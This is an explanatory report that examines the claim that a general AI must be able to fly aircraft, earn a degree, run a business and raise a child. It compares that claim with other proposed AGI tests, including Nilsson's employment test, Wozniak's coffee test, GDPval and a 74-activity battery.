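# Must a General Intelligence Fly Aircraft, Earn a Degree, Run a Business and Raise a Child?

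## What the claim says and how it can be read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose competence spans the range of things people can do. Researchers disagree about how to define that range, and there is no agreed test for whether a system covers it, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. One way to define the range is by example, so that a system counts as general only if it can fly an aircraft, earn a degree, run a business and raise a child.

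That demand is the four-task test. Its tasks are deliberately very different. A pilot may have seconds to correct a bad approach, while a degree takes years of reading and examinations. A business can run out of money even if its owner does everything right, and a child needs close to two decades of care that nobody grades. The exact list has no known author. The test also has a single-system condition, which requires one and the same system to do all four tasks. A company that owns an autopilot, an exam-taking program and a bookkeeping program has three specialists, and buying a fourth would not make the collection general.

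The argument also includes the complaint that when present-day AI can do such things at all, it relies on purpose-built solutions, meaning systems or additions to systems that people designed, trained or configured for that one task. If the complaint is right, the versatility belongs mostly to the engineers.

### Narrow and general systems

The opposite of a general system is a narrow one. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person and does little else. The usual example of a general machine is a large language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text and can then translate, summarise or write code without separate training for each. Musser wrote *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* after OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to. The article uses the calculator and the language model to distinguish how well a system performs from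 how wide a range of tasks it can do, which people often confuse. The first language models were already general, even though they were barely articulate.

The four-task test requires both breadth and roughly the level of a competent adult at each task. A system can therefore fail because it is too narrow or because it is broad but not good enough, and a verdict of "failed" does not show which.

The term AGI grew out of the contrast with narrow systems, but its earliest known use is in a 1997 paper about future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in tasks from "organizing and running a mine or a factory to piloting an airplane". These examples include one of the four abilities in this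 report's title, flying aircraft, and come close to a second, running a business. But Gubrud also wrote that such a system need not have any competence that its application does not strictly require, which seems to mean that a system built to run a factory would not have to be able to raise a child.

The word caught on separately, through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002 under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative, since narrow AI is real AI too, and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for Goertzel, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told the story in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. The book came out as Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial general intelligence*. Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's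 *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasted the new field with "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars, some of them extremely well.

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the existing term "strong AI". Its natural opposite, "weak AI", would needlessly insult the builders of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning, to do with whether a machine has a mind. Goertzel was not fully happy with "general" either, because he thinks no real system will ever be totally general, only more or less so. This view is hard to reconcile with any test that has a pass mark.

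### What exactly takes the test

Landing in a crosswind is a task, and competence at it is a skill. An ability is a more general capacity, such as memory or reasoning, that contributes to many tasks. A pilot who keeps track of altitude, fuel and a radio call at the same time uses working memory, which also helps with mental arithmetic. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats human cognition as an architecture of many distinct abilities.

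The four-task test looks only at tasks. The hope is that only a system with broad abilities could complete tasks this large, so success would show that it has those abilities. This inference sometimes works, but it is shaky in general because a result does not show how the system got it. For example, a student who has memorised last year's exam paper can give the same answers as one who understands the subject. IEEE cites this objection to reading much into a pass on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems for AI.

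The claim is also ambiguous about what "the system" is. A model is the trained network itself. A language model takes in text and produces more text, and by itself it cannot open a spreadsheet or remember earlier conversations. Engineers therefore put software around it, called a harness, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly until a job is finished. The system is the model and the harness together. IEEE describes such designs as wrapping a model in planning loops, tool use and external memory. A speaker at the World Science Festival argued that the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, is classical symbolic AI, and that most recent progress has come from such additions rather than from making models bigger.

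Suppose one model runs a shop in one harness and takes exams in another. The single-system condition holds if the system is the model alone, but not if it includes the harness, because then there are two systems that share a model. People also use instruments and notebooks, so using tools can hardly disqualify a machine by itself. The strength of the complaint depends on how much of the task-specific work the harness does, and who built that into it.

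### What one result predicts about another

If a human candidate passed three of the four tasks, most of us would be fairly confident about the fourth. Part of that confidence has a good statistical basis. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews later research, including the psychologist John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. Carroll found positive correlations in all of them, including some by researchers who had denied the effect. In each study, a common component called the general factor, or *g*, accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores, sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower domains such as memory or speed, from skill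 at the individual test, and from error and luck.

The usual calculation is short. Put the scores in a table with one row per person and one column per test, and work out the correlation between every pair of columns. Then find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that captures as much of the variation as any single sum can. If there are $K$ tests and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, that sum accounts for a share

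$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{K}$$

of the total. With completely unrelated tests the share would be $1/K$; with perfectly correlated ones it would be 1.

Researchers still don't know what produces the factor in people. It might reflect one underlying capacity. It might also be a by-product of testing, as in the sampling model that *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes, where any two tests correlate because they always share some basic processes. The correlation is useful for prediction whichever explanation is right. But *g* describes differences within a population, not the breadth of what its members can do. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a general factor in birds. This means that some pigeons tend to do better than others across tests, not that any pigeon has the range of abilities needed to earn a degree.

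Language models appear to show the same pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as if they were people sitting a battery of tests. Among the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation (the largest eigenvalue was 4.5), about double the human figure. The comparison with humans is misleading, however. Krakauer points out that the sample itself inflates the correlations, because it is a sequence of products in which early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything. The models also learned from overlapping text, and laboratories tune them against known benchmarks. When Krakauer split the models by period, using four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among the four released from September 2024, when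 models specialised for step-by-step reasoning appeared. With so few models, the fall is suggestive at best.

The bigger problem is that every test in these batteries is taken on a screen. The correlations support a guess about how a language model will do on another written benchmark, but not about how it would land an aircraft in a crosswind, because none of the tests resembled that task.

Machines can fail at things nobody would think to check in a person with the same results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and then gave ten models some tests that clinicians use on patients. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. People found it hard to remember where they had looked, but were nearly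 perfect when they could see a record of their past moves. The models had that record all along, yet several still scored near zero on the harder version when the boxes were shown as pictures, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. Newer models may well do better, but someone would still have to check that a machine that can do the hard part of a task can also do the easy part, which is nearly always true of a person.

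The human inference has limits too. Intelligence scores correlate strongly with school results and moderately with performance at work, but Deary and colleagues warn that the tests miss much of what distinguishes people. The tests presumably don't measure patience with a two-year-old, for example.

### Three readings of "must be able to"

Most disagreement about the four-task test comes from the words "can" and "able to". There are at least three things they might mean.

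On the achievement reading, the system must already have flown an aircraft, earned a degree, run a business and raised a child. On the readiness reading, it must be able to do these things now, without further training, even if no one has ever let it try. This is close to the approach Google DeepMind researchers took in their 2023 scheme for grading AI systems. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that they looked at demonstrations of what an AI can do and left aside how it does it. On the learning reading, the system must be able to learn the four tasks about as a person would. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early essay on the subject, describes generality as this kind of adaptability, in which a system with the right core capabilities should learn suitable responses in many different environments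 on its own.

The readings give different results for flying an aircraft. Suppose a system trained on ten million simulated flights could fly a real airliner safely tomorrow, but no regulator has let it near one. It passes the readiness reading but fails the achievement reading, because it has never flown. It probably also fails the learning reading, because no person needs ten million flights to learn, and its builders would have to start again to make it fly a helicopter. An office worker who has never had a flying lesson fails on achievement and readiness, but would very likely pass on learning, because she could probably fly a light aircraft alone after some dozens of hours with an instructor. An autopilot in daily service passes on achievement and, for the aircraft it was designed for, on readiness, but it fails on learning because it will never learn anything.

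Most people would agree that the office worker is the generally intelligent one of the three, and she passes only under the learning reading. This supports that reading, but it is also the hardest to apply, because "about as a person would" leaves several questions open, such as how many lessons are allowed and whether a new training run by the manufacturer counts as the system's own learning or as building a different system.

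The achievement reading, by contrast, is easy to check but measures some of the wrong things. A system first switched on this year cannot have raised a child to adulthood before the 2040s, however capable it is. Gubrud noted in 1997 that such a machine could also be duplicated without a twenty-year education. A new copy of a system with a splendid record would behave identically but have no record of its own, and it would be odd if the original were general and the copy were not. So although a record is excellent evidence of what a system can do, it is a poor way to define general intelligence.

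The strength of the complaint about purpose-built solutions also depends on the reading. If only the achievement counts, a flight by a purpose-built system still qualifies, and the complaint matters only where it shows that separate systems did the separate tasks. If learning counts, the complaint is close to decisive, because wherever engineers worked out how to do the task and built the answer in, the engineers did the learning.

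### Necessary and sufficient

"General only if it can do all four" states a necessary condition, meaning that a system that can't do all four is not general. It does not mean that any system that can do all four is general, which would be a sufficient condition. People easily confuse the two, but evidence that would refute one would not refute the other.

A general intelligence that fails the test would refute the necessity claim. The most likely counterexamples are systems that lack something incidental to intelligence, such as hands, legal standing to register a company, or a family willing to entrust them with a child. A defender of the claim must either maintain that these are failures of intelligence or restate the test so that it supplies the hands and permissions and measures only judgment.

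A system that can do all four things without being general would refute the sufficiency claim. One way to build it is to put four specialist systems in one box, with a switch that sends each request to the right one. The single-system condition is meant to exclude this, but the box is one system by most ordinary standards, so the condition needs a further clause about how the parts share knowledge. Anyone who makes the companion complaint, that the solutions are purpose-built, must also believe that passing is not sufficient, because otherwise it would not matter how the solutions were built. They therefore need some account of generality beyond the list.

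The general factor bears on whether success at all four tasks is sufficient to show general intelligence, and has little to do with whether it is necessary. Human abilities are correlated, so a person who succeeds at four such different tasks is probably competent at a fifth that nobody tested. A machine's success is good evidence that it can do those four tasks, but how much it shows about other tasks depends on how the machine came to do the four.

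## The case for judging generality by whole human undertakings

The four-task list has no known author, so the most similar examples are the best guide to its reasoning. One comes from Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, Ng told Fast Company in February 2026 that AGI means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an interview at Davos a month earlier, in which Ng gave times for similar tasks: five years for the thesis and minutes for learning to drive a truck through a jungle.

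Ng's examples include driving a vehicle and earning a doctorate, but not running a business or raising a child. A bigger difference is that Ng's examples only illustrate the word "any", while the four tasks make up the whole test. A system that could write a thesis and drive a truck but couldn't learn bookkeeping would therefore still fall short of Ng's standard.

Put as charitably as possible, the argument for the test goes like this:

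1. A mind can be general, because one person can learn to fly an aircraft, earn a degree, run a business and raise a child.
2. The four undertakings have little in common, so competence at one does not supply most of what the others require.
3. In a machine, success at one is weak evidence about the rest, because its builders may have found a way of doing that one thing which leads nowhere else.
4. Between them, the four cover human activity well enough that a system able to do them all would have no large gaps.
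5. Therefore only success at all four, by one system, shows that a machine is general.

This conclusion is only about evidence, since a general machine might never get the chance to take the test. The stronger claim, that a system is general only if it can do all four, also requires that any general system could do each of them given the chance. That is fairly plausible on the learning reading, where the standard is a person. The premise about covering human activity is much less plausible, and it is the easiest to leave unstated.

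### Falcons, whales and people

Most writers assume that people are general. *A Definition of AGI* treats humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the similar view that people are paradigm cases of general intelligence, and that we can know this without knowing exactly where its boundary lies. But this assumption comes close to making people general by definition.

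*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more informative argument. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Neither would survive in the other's place. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, in machines they designed. Our ancestors did not live in the deep ocean, and natural selection never rewarded them for soaring, so we can't have inherited an instinct for either. We must have inherited some much more widely useful ability to learn and solve problems.

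This is good evidence that human competence reaches far beyond anything evolution prepared us for. It is weaker evidence about a single mind, since no individual worked out from scratch how to fly better than a falcon. Large numbers of engineers did that over generations, and today's pilots inherit the result. An individual pilot's achievement is more modest but still impressive, because it shows that an ordinary brain can quickly learn a skill with no evolutionary precedent. Driving is similar. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts a teenager's learning time at under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's robotaxis had by then logged millions of hours and were still working up to snow and highways.

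In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel use almost the same places to argue the opposite. They list the deep sea and the middle of the sky among the environments where a person's plans would quickly fail. People also can't sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also doubt that humans are truly general, and conclude that AI should specialise.

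I think the two sides mean different things by generality. People look specialised if it means coping immediately with any situation, since someone dropped into the mid-Atlantic drowns. They look remarkably general if it means coping eventually, with tools, teachers and time, since a society that wants to explore the Atlantic builds submarines. The four-task argument needs only the second kind of generality, and only enough of it to cover the four tasks. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes no larger claim. It acknowledges that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, and that generality comes in degrees.

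### What each task demands

Flying is the only one of the four undertakings in which a person can't pause to think. An aircraft close to its stalling speed keeps slowing down while the pilot decides what to do. The pilot has to make constant small corrections to keep speed, attitude and rate of descent within limits, sometimes in cloud, where the sense of balance is misleading. Mistakes made within a minute can kill everyone on board. But the goal is clear, the physics stays the same, and most emergencies have a written procedure.

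Almost nothing in a degree happens quickly. The student has to learn several years of material, with later courses building on earlier ones, and then produce it on demand in an examination or dissertation. Examiners already know the answers to most of the questions they set, and nearly all the material exists as text.

Someone running a business has to work out which problems need solving. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay based on discussions with people from AI laboratories, universities and companies, divides the job into choosing a good idea, deciding when to persist and when to change course, hiring, not getting cheated, and keeping track of everything that has happened since the firm began. Competitors make all of this harder because they respond. A price that was right on Monday may be wrong by Friday if a rival has cut theirs. Feedback is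 also poor, because whether a decision makes money doesn't reliably show whether it was sound.

The same essay considers one small part of raising a child, planning a single summer. Someone has to find out what the child enjoys and which camps have places, fit these around the schedules of friends, relatives and carers, and keep track of hundreds of constraints without a mistake. That plan covers a few weeks out of about eighteen years, and the child keeps changing throughout. A rule that protects a three-year-old would stifle a thirteen-year-old, who will also want a say in the rules. A parent cannot give up on a failed attempt and start another, as a business owner can. Parents also have to make themselves less necessary, an unusual goal compared with those of the other three tasks.

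The premise that the four tasks have little in common is true of the skills they require, but only partly true of the abilities behind those skills. A pilot on a bad approach, a student with a failing thesis and an owner with an unsold product all have to notice that a plan isn't working, give it up in time and know when to ask for help. When the essay's contributors discussed where AI would struggle with real work, they broadly agreed that learning and memory were among the biggest barriers. An AI that properly solved that problem would presumably improve at several of these tasks together.

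### Why not use a shorter test?

Giving a machine a few thousand short questions would be far cheaper than testing it on whole undertakings, but whoever writes a test question has already done most of the work by defining the problem and selecting the relevant facts. In a business or a family, finding the problem is often the harder part. *If AGI Means Everything People Do* criticizes benchmarks for measuring only what is easy to measure. It gives the example of a support specialist at a software company, who has to learn about new features and bugs as they appear and judge when to pass a case on. A ten-minute question cannot show whether a system remembers what it learned two months earlier.

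Length also exposes errors that a short test hides. Suppose a job has 200 steps, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time, independently. It would score 99% on a test of single steps. If it never corrected a mistake, it would finish the whole job without one only

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

of the time. People aren't flawless at every step either. They get through long jobs largely because they notice their mistakes and repair them, and a long undertaking tests this directly.

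Ng (2026) also points out in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that almost all benchmarks fix their questions in advance, so development teams end up tuning their models to the published questions, at least indirectly. Any fixed set of questions also covers only a narrow part of intelligence. It is harder to tune a system for a particular market or a particular child, because the problems they present change from year to year.

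Long tests also have serious drawbacks. You can't learn much from one business, since it may have thrived on luck, whereas luck averages out over a thousand short questions. If an upbringing goes wrong in its sixth year, you can't tell from the failure which ability was missing, and nobody can run the same childhood again to find out. Whole undertakings tend to be more realistic than short questions but less precise. For a claim as sweeping as generality, I'd give more weight to realism, but only if the shorter tests are used too.

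### How much four successes prove

Some AI systems have succeeded at one task without that success carrying over to others. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) describes two from IBM. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 100 to 200 million positions a second, but the insight behind it proved much harder to apply to anything else. Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Because a general-knowledge quiz seems to test broad ability, IBM then tried to turn Watson into a physician, but ended up with assistants for routine tasks.

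Those machines worked very differently from today's language models, so they are weaker evidence than they once seemed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world. A model's verbal and reasoning abilities are also not cleanly separated, whereas a person with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics. If this is right, a language model that earned a degree would already have some of the abilities needed to run a business.

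Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue instead that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, poor at others, and liable to blunders that few people would make, so excellent results on one kind of task cannot justify assumptions about the rest. Jack Morris made a similar point in a joke quoted at the start of *If AGI Means Everything People Do*, that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. A mathematician replied in the comments that a person who proved such a result would have shown judgement, memory and the ability to manage complexity. The mathematician allowed that AI might find a more brute-force route, as it did in chess, and a proof found that way would be weaker evidence of those qualities.

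For tasks done in text, the correlations between written benchmarks support Agüera y Arcas's position, but they don't predict how well a system would fly an aircraft. The amount of transfer between tasks determines what requiring all four achieves.

Take a system that passes each task with probability 0.8. If the results are independent, it passes all four with probability

$$0.8^4 = 0.4096,$$

or about 0.41. If the results move together completely, so that a system which passes one passes them all, the figure is 0.8. It may help to picture a hundred systems, of which eighty pass each task. When the same eighty pass every time, eighty pass the whole test. When passes fall independently, about forty-one do. And if the failures were spread out as much as possible, with a different twenty systems failing each task, only twenty would pass everything.

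When results on the four tasks rise and fall together, requiring all four is harmless but pointless, because the result of the flight alone would predict the others. When results are independent, the requirement is severe, but meeting it shows only that the system can do those four things. It is no evidence of generality, because the system's chance of passing a fifth task is still 0.8, the same as before it started.

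The argument therefore needs something in between, and a small model shows how that could work. Suppose half of all candidate systems are general and pass each task with probability 0.95. The other half are patchworks, good at whatever their builders happened to work on, and pass each with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, and within each group the results are independent. One pass raises the probability that a system is general only from 0.5 to 0.59. Four passes raise it to

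$$\frac{0.95^4}{0.95^4 + 0.65^4} \approx 0.82.$$

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the premise of weak evidence should imply. Several very different successes together are considerable evidence of generality, even though each is only slight evidence on its own.

Strictness also has a drawback in the model, because nearly one in five of the general systems fails at least one task and is rejected. If the examiner forgives one failure, 99% of the general systems pass, but so do 56% of the patchworks, up from 18%. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose leniency for their ten-task test, in which eight successes count as strong evidence, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In practice, the tasks also won't be equally hard. If a system nearly always passes three tasks but passes the fourth only one time in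 ten, it can pass all four at most one time in ten, so requiring all four mainly tests the hardest task.

All of these sums assume the single-system condition, and AGI Society gives a recent case in which one system could easily be credited with another's work. Within days of claims that its GPT-6 Astra was AGI, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The result is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

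### Who picks the tasks?

The remaining premise is that these four tasks represent human activity. But they describe a rather particular life, that of a prosperous, educated person in a rich modern country. Most people in history never saw an aircraft or a university. A list from a farming village might include growing enough food in a bad year, building a house, nursing a dying parent and settling a quarrel between neighbours. These tasks differ from each other at least as much as the original four do, and it isn't obvious that a machine able to do either set could do the other.

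People tend to choose tasks that suit their own purposes. Mark Gubrud was writing about arms races in 1997, so his examples in *Nanotechnology and International Security* include analysing intelligence data and planning a battle, alongside the factory and the aeroplane. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a single test, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that AGI had already arrived by that standard, then hedged about how long the company would have to last (Fortune, 2026). By Ng's definition, the industry was still very far from AGI that same winter. The machines were much the same in both cases, so the verdicts differed almost entirely because the standards did.

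Drawing tasks at random, rather than choosing them by taste, would require a full catalogue of what people do, and nobody has one. *If AGI Means Everything People Do* lists some jobs, such as therapist, corporate lawyer, advice nurse and salesperson, but says a complete list would run for pages, even without unpaid and physical work. Someone would also have to decide what counts as one task, and whether comforting a friend should weigh as much as filing a tax return. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of doing this would be arbitrary, because for any scoring scheme there will be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result.

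Four tasks would be too few to establish generality even if they were drawn at random from a complete catalogue of human tasks. If a system can do a share $q$ of all the tasks, its chance of passing all four is $q^4$. A system that can do just under half of them ($q = 0.47$) would pass all four about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard four passes support only the claim that a system can do roughly half of what people do. To support a claim of nine-tenths, it would have to pass 29 random tasks in a row.

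Builders can also prepare for a list that everyone knows in advance. They could work on flying, degrees, businesses and children one at a time, and the result might be the patchwork that the test was meant to detect. Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the task is kept secret until the test begins. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely on a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with continuing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. This guards against preparation better than any published list can, but it leaves out everything that needs a body, and each trial still samples only one job.

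Secrecy also works best for short tasks, while the case for whole undertakings rests largely on their length. A judge can keep a week's work secret until it begins, but nobody can do that with raising a child, and over eighteen years the builders would have time to see what was going wrong and add a fix.

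## Lists of tasks proposed as tests of AGI

People were listing what a general machine should be able to do long before the term AGI existed. According to Scientific American, in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. These tasks are about as varied as those in the four-task test, but the prediction is hard to check because someone would have to decide how well the machine must read Shakespeare and who must judge the joke. Such decisions turn a list into a task battery, a set of different tasks that one system attempts so that others can judge how general it is. A usable battery needs a pass mark, an examiner, and rules about what help the system may have.

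### Any job that pays

The employment test, proposed by Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, uses the thousands of jobs that people do as its list of tasks. In a 2005 article, Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote the passage and adopt it as a practical goal for the field. Nilsson added the condition that engineers should build general-purpose systems that start with a limited (though still extensive) set of abilities and learn the jobs by being taught, rather than build a special-purpose system for each job.

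Nilsson's list comes from the labour market, so it doesn't depend on his own preferences about which tasks to include. Employers also already know how to train newcomers and judge whether their work is good enough. But "most" is vague, because it could refer to job titles or to workers. In an economy with a million drivers and two thousand actuaries, a machine that can replace only the actuaries does much better if the examiner counts titles, since each occupation has just one. Counting only paid work also produces some odd results, such as including childcare by a nanny but excluding the same care by a parent.

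If human-level AI exists, most jobs can be automated, but the reverse doesn't follow, because thousands of special-purpose machines could also automate them. Employment statistics might look the same in either case.

Nobody can test a machine in thousands of jobs, so newer versions of the test use a sample. One of them, GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other members of the same profession then compare a model's version with a human's, without knowing which is which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, when graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons.

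A month later the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files the freelancers had received. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

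Two samples of paid computer work, taken within weeks of each other, gave success rates of nearly one in two (GDPval) and one in forty (the Remote Labor Index). Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a piece of work. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and ends in a document or similar file. A Remote Labor Index project typically took a freelancer more than ten hours, and a single corrupt file or missing scene can make the whole delivery worthless. Both results predate current models by about a year, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they show how much the result of an employment test can depend on the unit of work. Even a perfect score on both would fall short of Nilsson's standard, because neither sample includes manual jobs.

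### The robot student and the stranger's kitchen

Ben Goertzel proposed earning a degree as a complete test of AGI. A robot would enrol at a university, take the same classes as the human students, pass them and receive a degree. The university already has examiners and a pass mark, and the robot would face the same conditions as every other student.

Enrolment is an important part of the robot student test because a student has to interpret vague assignments, work with others on group projects and plan several years of work. If a machine only sat the final exams, the test would be just a written benchmark. A degree also certifies only one subject. Employers treat it as a sign of wider competence because of their experience with human graduates, which may not apply to a robot.

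The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a test with rules. The robot starts outside the door of an ordinary home. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to the householder, and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and has to for some of these steps, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics.

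This is hard because nobody has prepared the problem. In a typical robotics experiment, the researchers decide where the objects are and what counts as the task, whereas here the robot has to discover for itself that the filters have run out. Adams and colleagues compare the robot with a ten-year-old who, after a week of practice in various homes, could make coffee in the vast majority of others. They don't say how many homes the robot must succeed in, but success in one kitchen would clearly show much less ability than the child has.

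They also thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. A builder could load the robot with a database of every coffee machine on the market, but could not program in advance the movements for every machine in every cramped kitchen. They argued that the only economical approach would be to build a robot that learns, and that such a robot could learn similar household chores too. This is a prediction about costs, and a company with enough money could instead train a robot in thousands of kitchens and end up with a very good coffee specialist. Asking the robot to do a different chore after making the coffee, such as changing a bed, would help show whether it was one.

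### Seven scenarios from a workshop

The coffee test is the last of seven scenarios that Adams and colleagues set out after a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. The group wanted milestones on the way to AGI and arranged them roughly in the order a person develops, from birth to adulthood.

In the video-game scenario, a system has to learn many games, including some that its developers had never heard of before the competition. It gets only the picture, the sound and a controller, and has to work out the rules by experimenting. It receives the score as a kind of pleasure or pain. The suggested games range from Pong, which might be too hard to start with, to shooters and flight simulators. In the preschool scenario, a robot or virtual character plays with blocks and balls, talks with people and acts out roles, while researchers give it adapted versions of the tests that psychologists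 use on young children.

Two further scenarios concern understanding. In the first, the system works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. Early books tell much of the story in pictures, so it has to recognise who is doing what from a single pose. Later it has to criticise a text, for example by asking what the writer was trying to achieve. In the second, it watches a film or a play and retells it in words, or turns a written story into a film sequence.

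The school scenario comes closest to earning a degree. An artificial student joins a real high-school class as a figure on a large screen. Examiners assess what it learns, how it solves problems, how it gets on with its classmates and whether they learn more or less with it there. The system can rely on equipment for sight and hearing or, if necessary, on hidden human staff the students should not know about.

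That arrangement lets researchers study learning without first solving speech recognition, which was a sensible compromise in 2012 but would be a serious flaw in a test of generality. If hidden staff interpret a classmate's sarcastic gesture for the system, they have done part of what the test was supposed to measure. Most of the scenarios also lack a pass mark, since the group wanted to map the field, not certify systems. And because different research teams could start from different scenarios, there was no guarantee that their results would ever be combined in one machine. Adams and colleagues repeat Laird and Wray's earlier warning that a design which meets some of the requirements may not extend to the others.

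Adams and colleagues' most useful contribution to the question of generality is a condition that applies to all their scenarios. New tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system, though it may restructure itself, even drastically. IBM's quiz champion Watson fails this condition, because moving it to insurance would have taken substantial reprogramming and a lot of human work to score relevant data. Adams and colleagues liken this to giving a person brain surgery before each new kind of task. The condition doesn't set a required level of performance, so it can be added to any other battery, including the four-task test.

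### Seventy-four short courses

The opposite strategy is to make the list long enough to avoid the objection that something is missing. Gómez-Ramírez and Kieninger (2023), in *A Holistic Test for (Artificial) General Intelligence*, ask for at least seventy activities and list 74. They choose activities for each of the distinct intelligences that people have in the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory, such as linguistic, musical and interpersonal intelligence.

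The candidate has to learn the basics of chess, elementary chemistry, differential geometry, farming, hunting, judo, ballet and theology. It has to speak beginner's Mandarin, Spanish, English and Hindi, and perform eight musical parts, including piano, trombone and singing. Fifteen of the activities are physical. Eight are social, including charity work and making someone laugh or feel courage through conversation alone. Four involve setting goals and revising plans, probably the closest the list comes to running a business. The list doesn't include raising a child or flying aircraft.

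Seven experts examine each activity, so the committees would have 518 places to fill. The candidate first learns the basics, then takes a standard test on them, and finally attempts a problem that requires combining them in a new way. The three parts count for 40, 40 and 20 per cent of a mark out of ten. The committees set the level so that an average healthy 25-year-old with no training in the subject would score at least 6. A candidate who gets no marks for the final problem can still reach 6 by earning three-quarters of the marks in the other two parts.

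It is less clear how the 74 marks combine. The definition requires intelligent performance across the whole collection, but Gómez-Ramírez and Kieninger also speak of one overall score, and the two can come apart badly. If a candidate has to pass every activity and has a 98% chance on each, independently, its chance of passing them all is

$$0.98^{74} \approx 0.22.$$

If only the average matters, a candidate could score near zero on all fifteen physical activities and still average 6 by scoring about 7.5 on the other 59. The list could therefore be nearly impossible or fairly forgiving, depending on how it is scored.

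This battery gives most of its marks for learning a subject from scratch, which fits well with the view that general intelligence is the ability to learn. Few other batteries do this. But the test works only if the candidate arrives untrained. A language model has typically been trained on thousands of chemistry textbooks before the first lesson, so a high mark in chemistry would show what it already knew. A skill that is hard to learn from text, such as playing the trombone, might be a fairer test.

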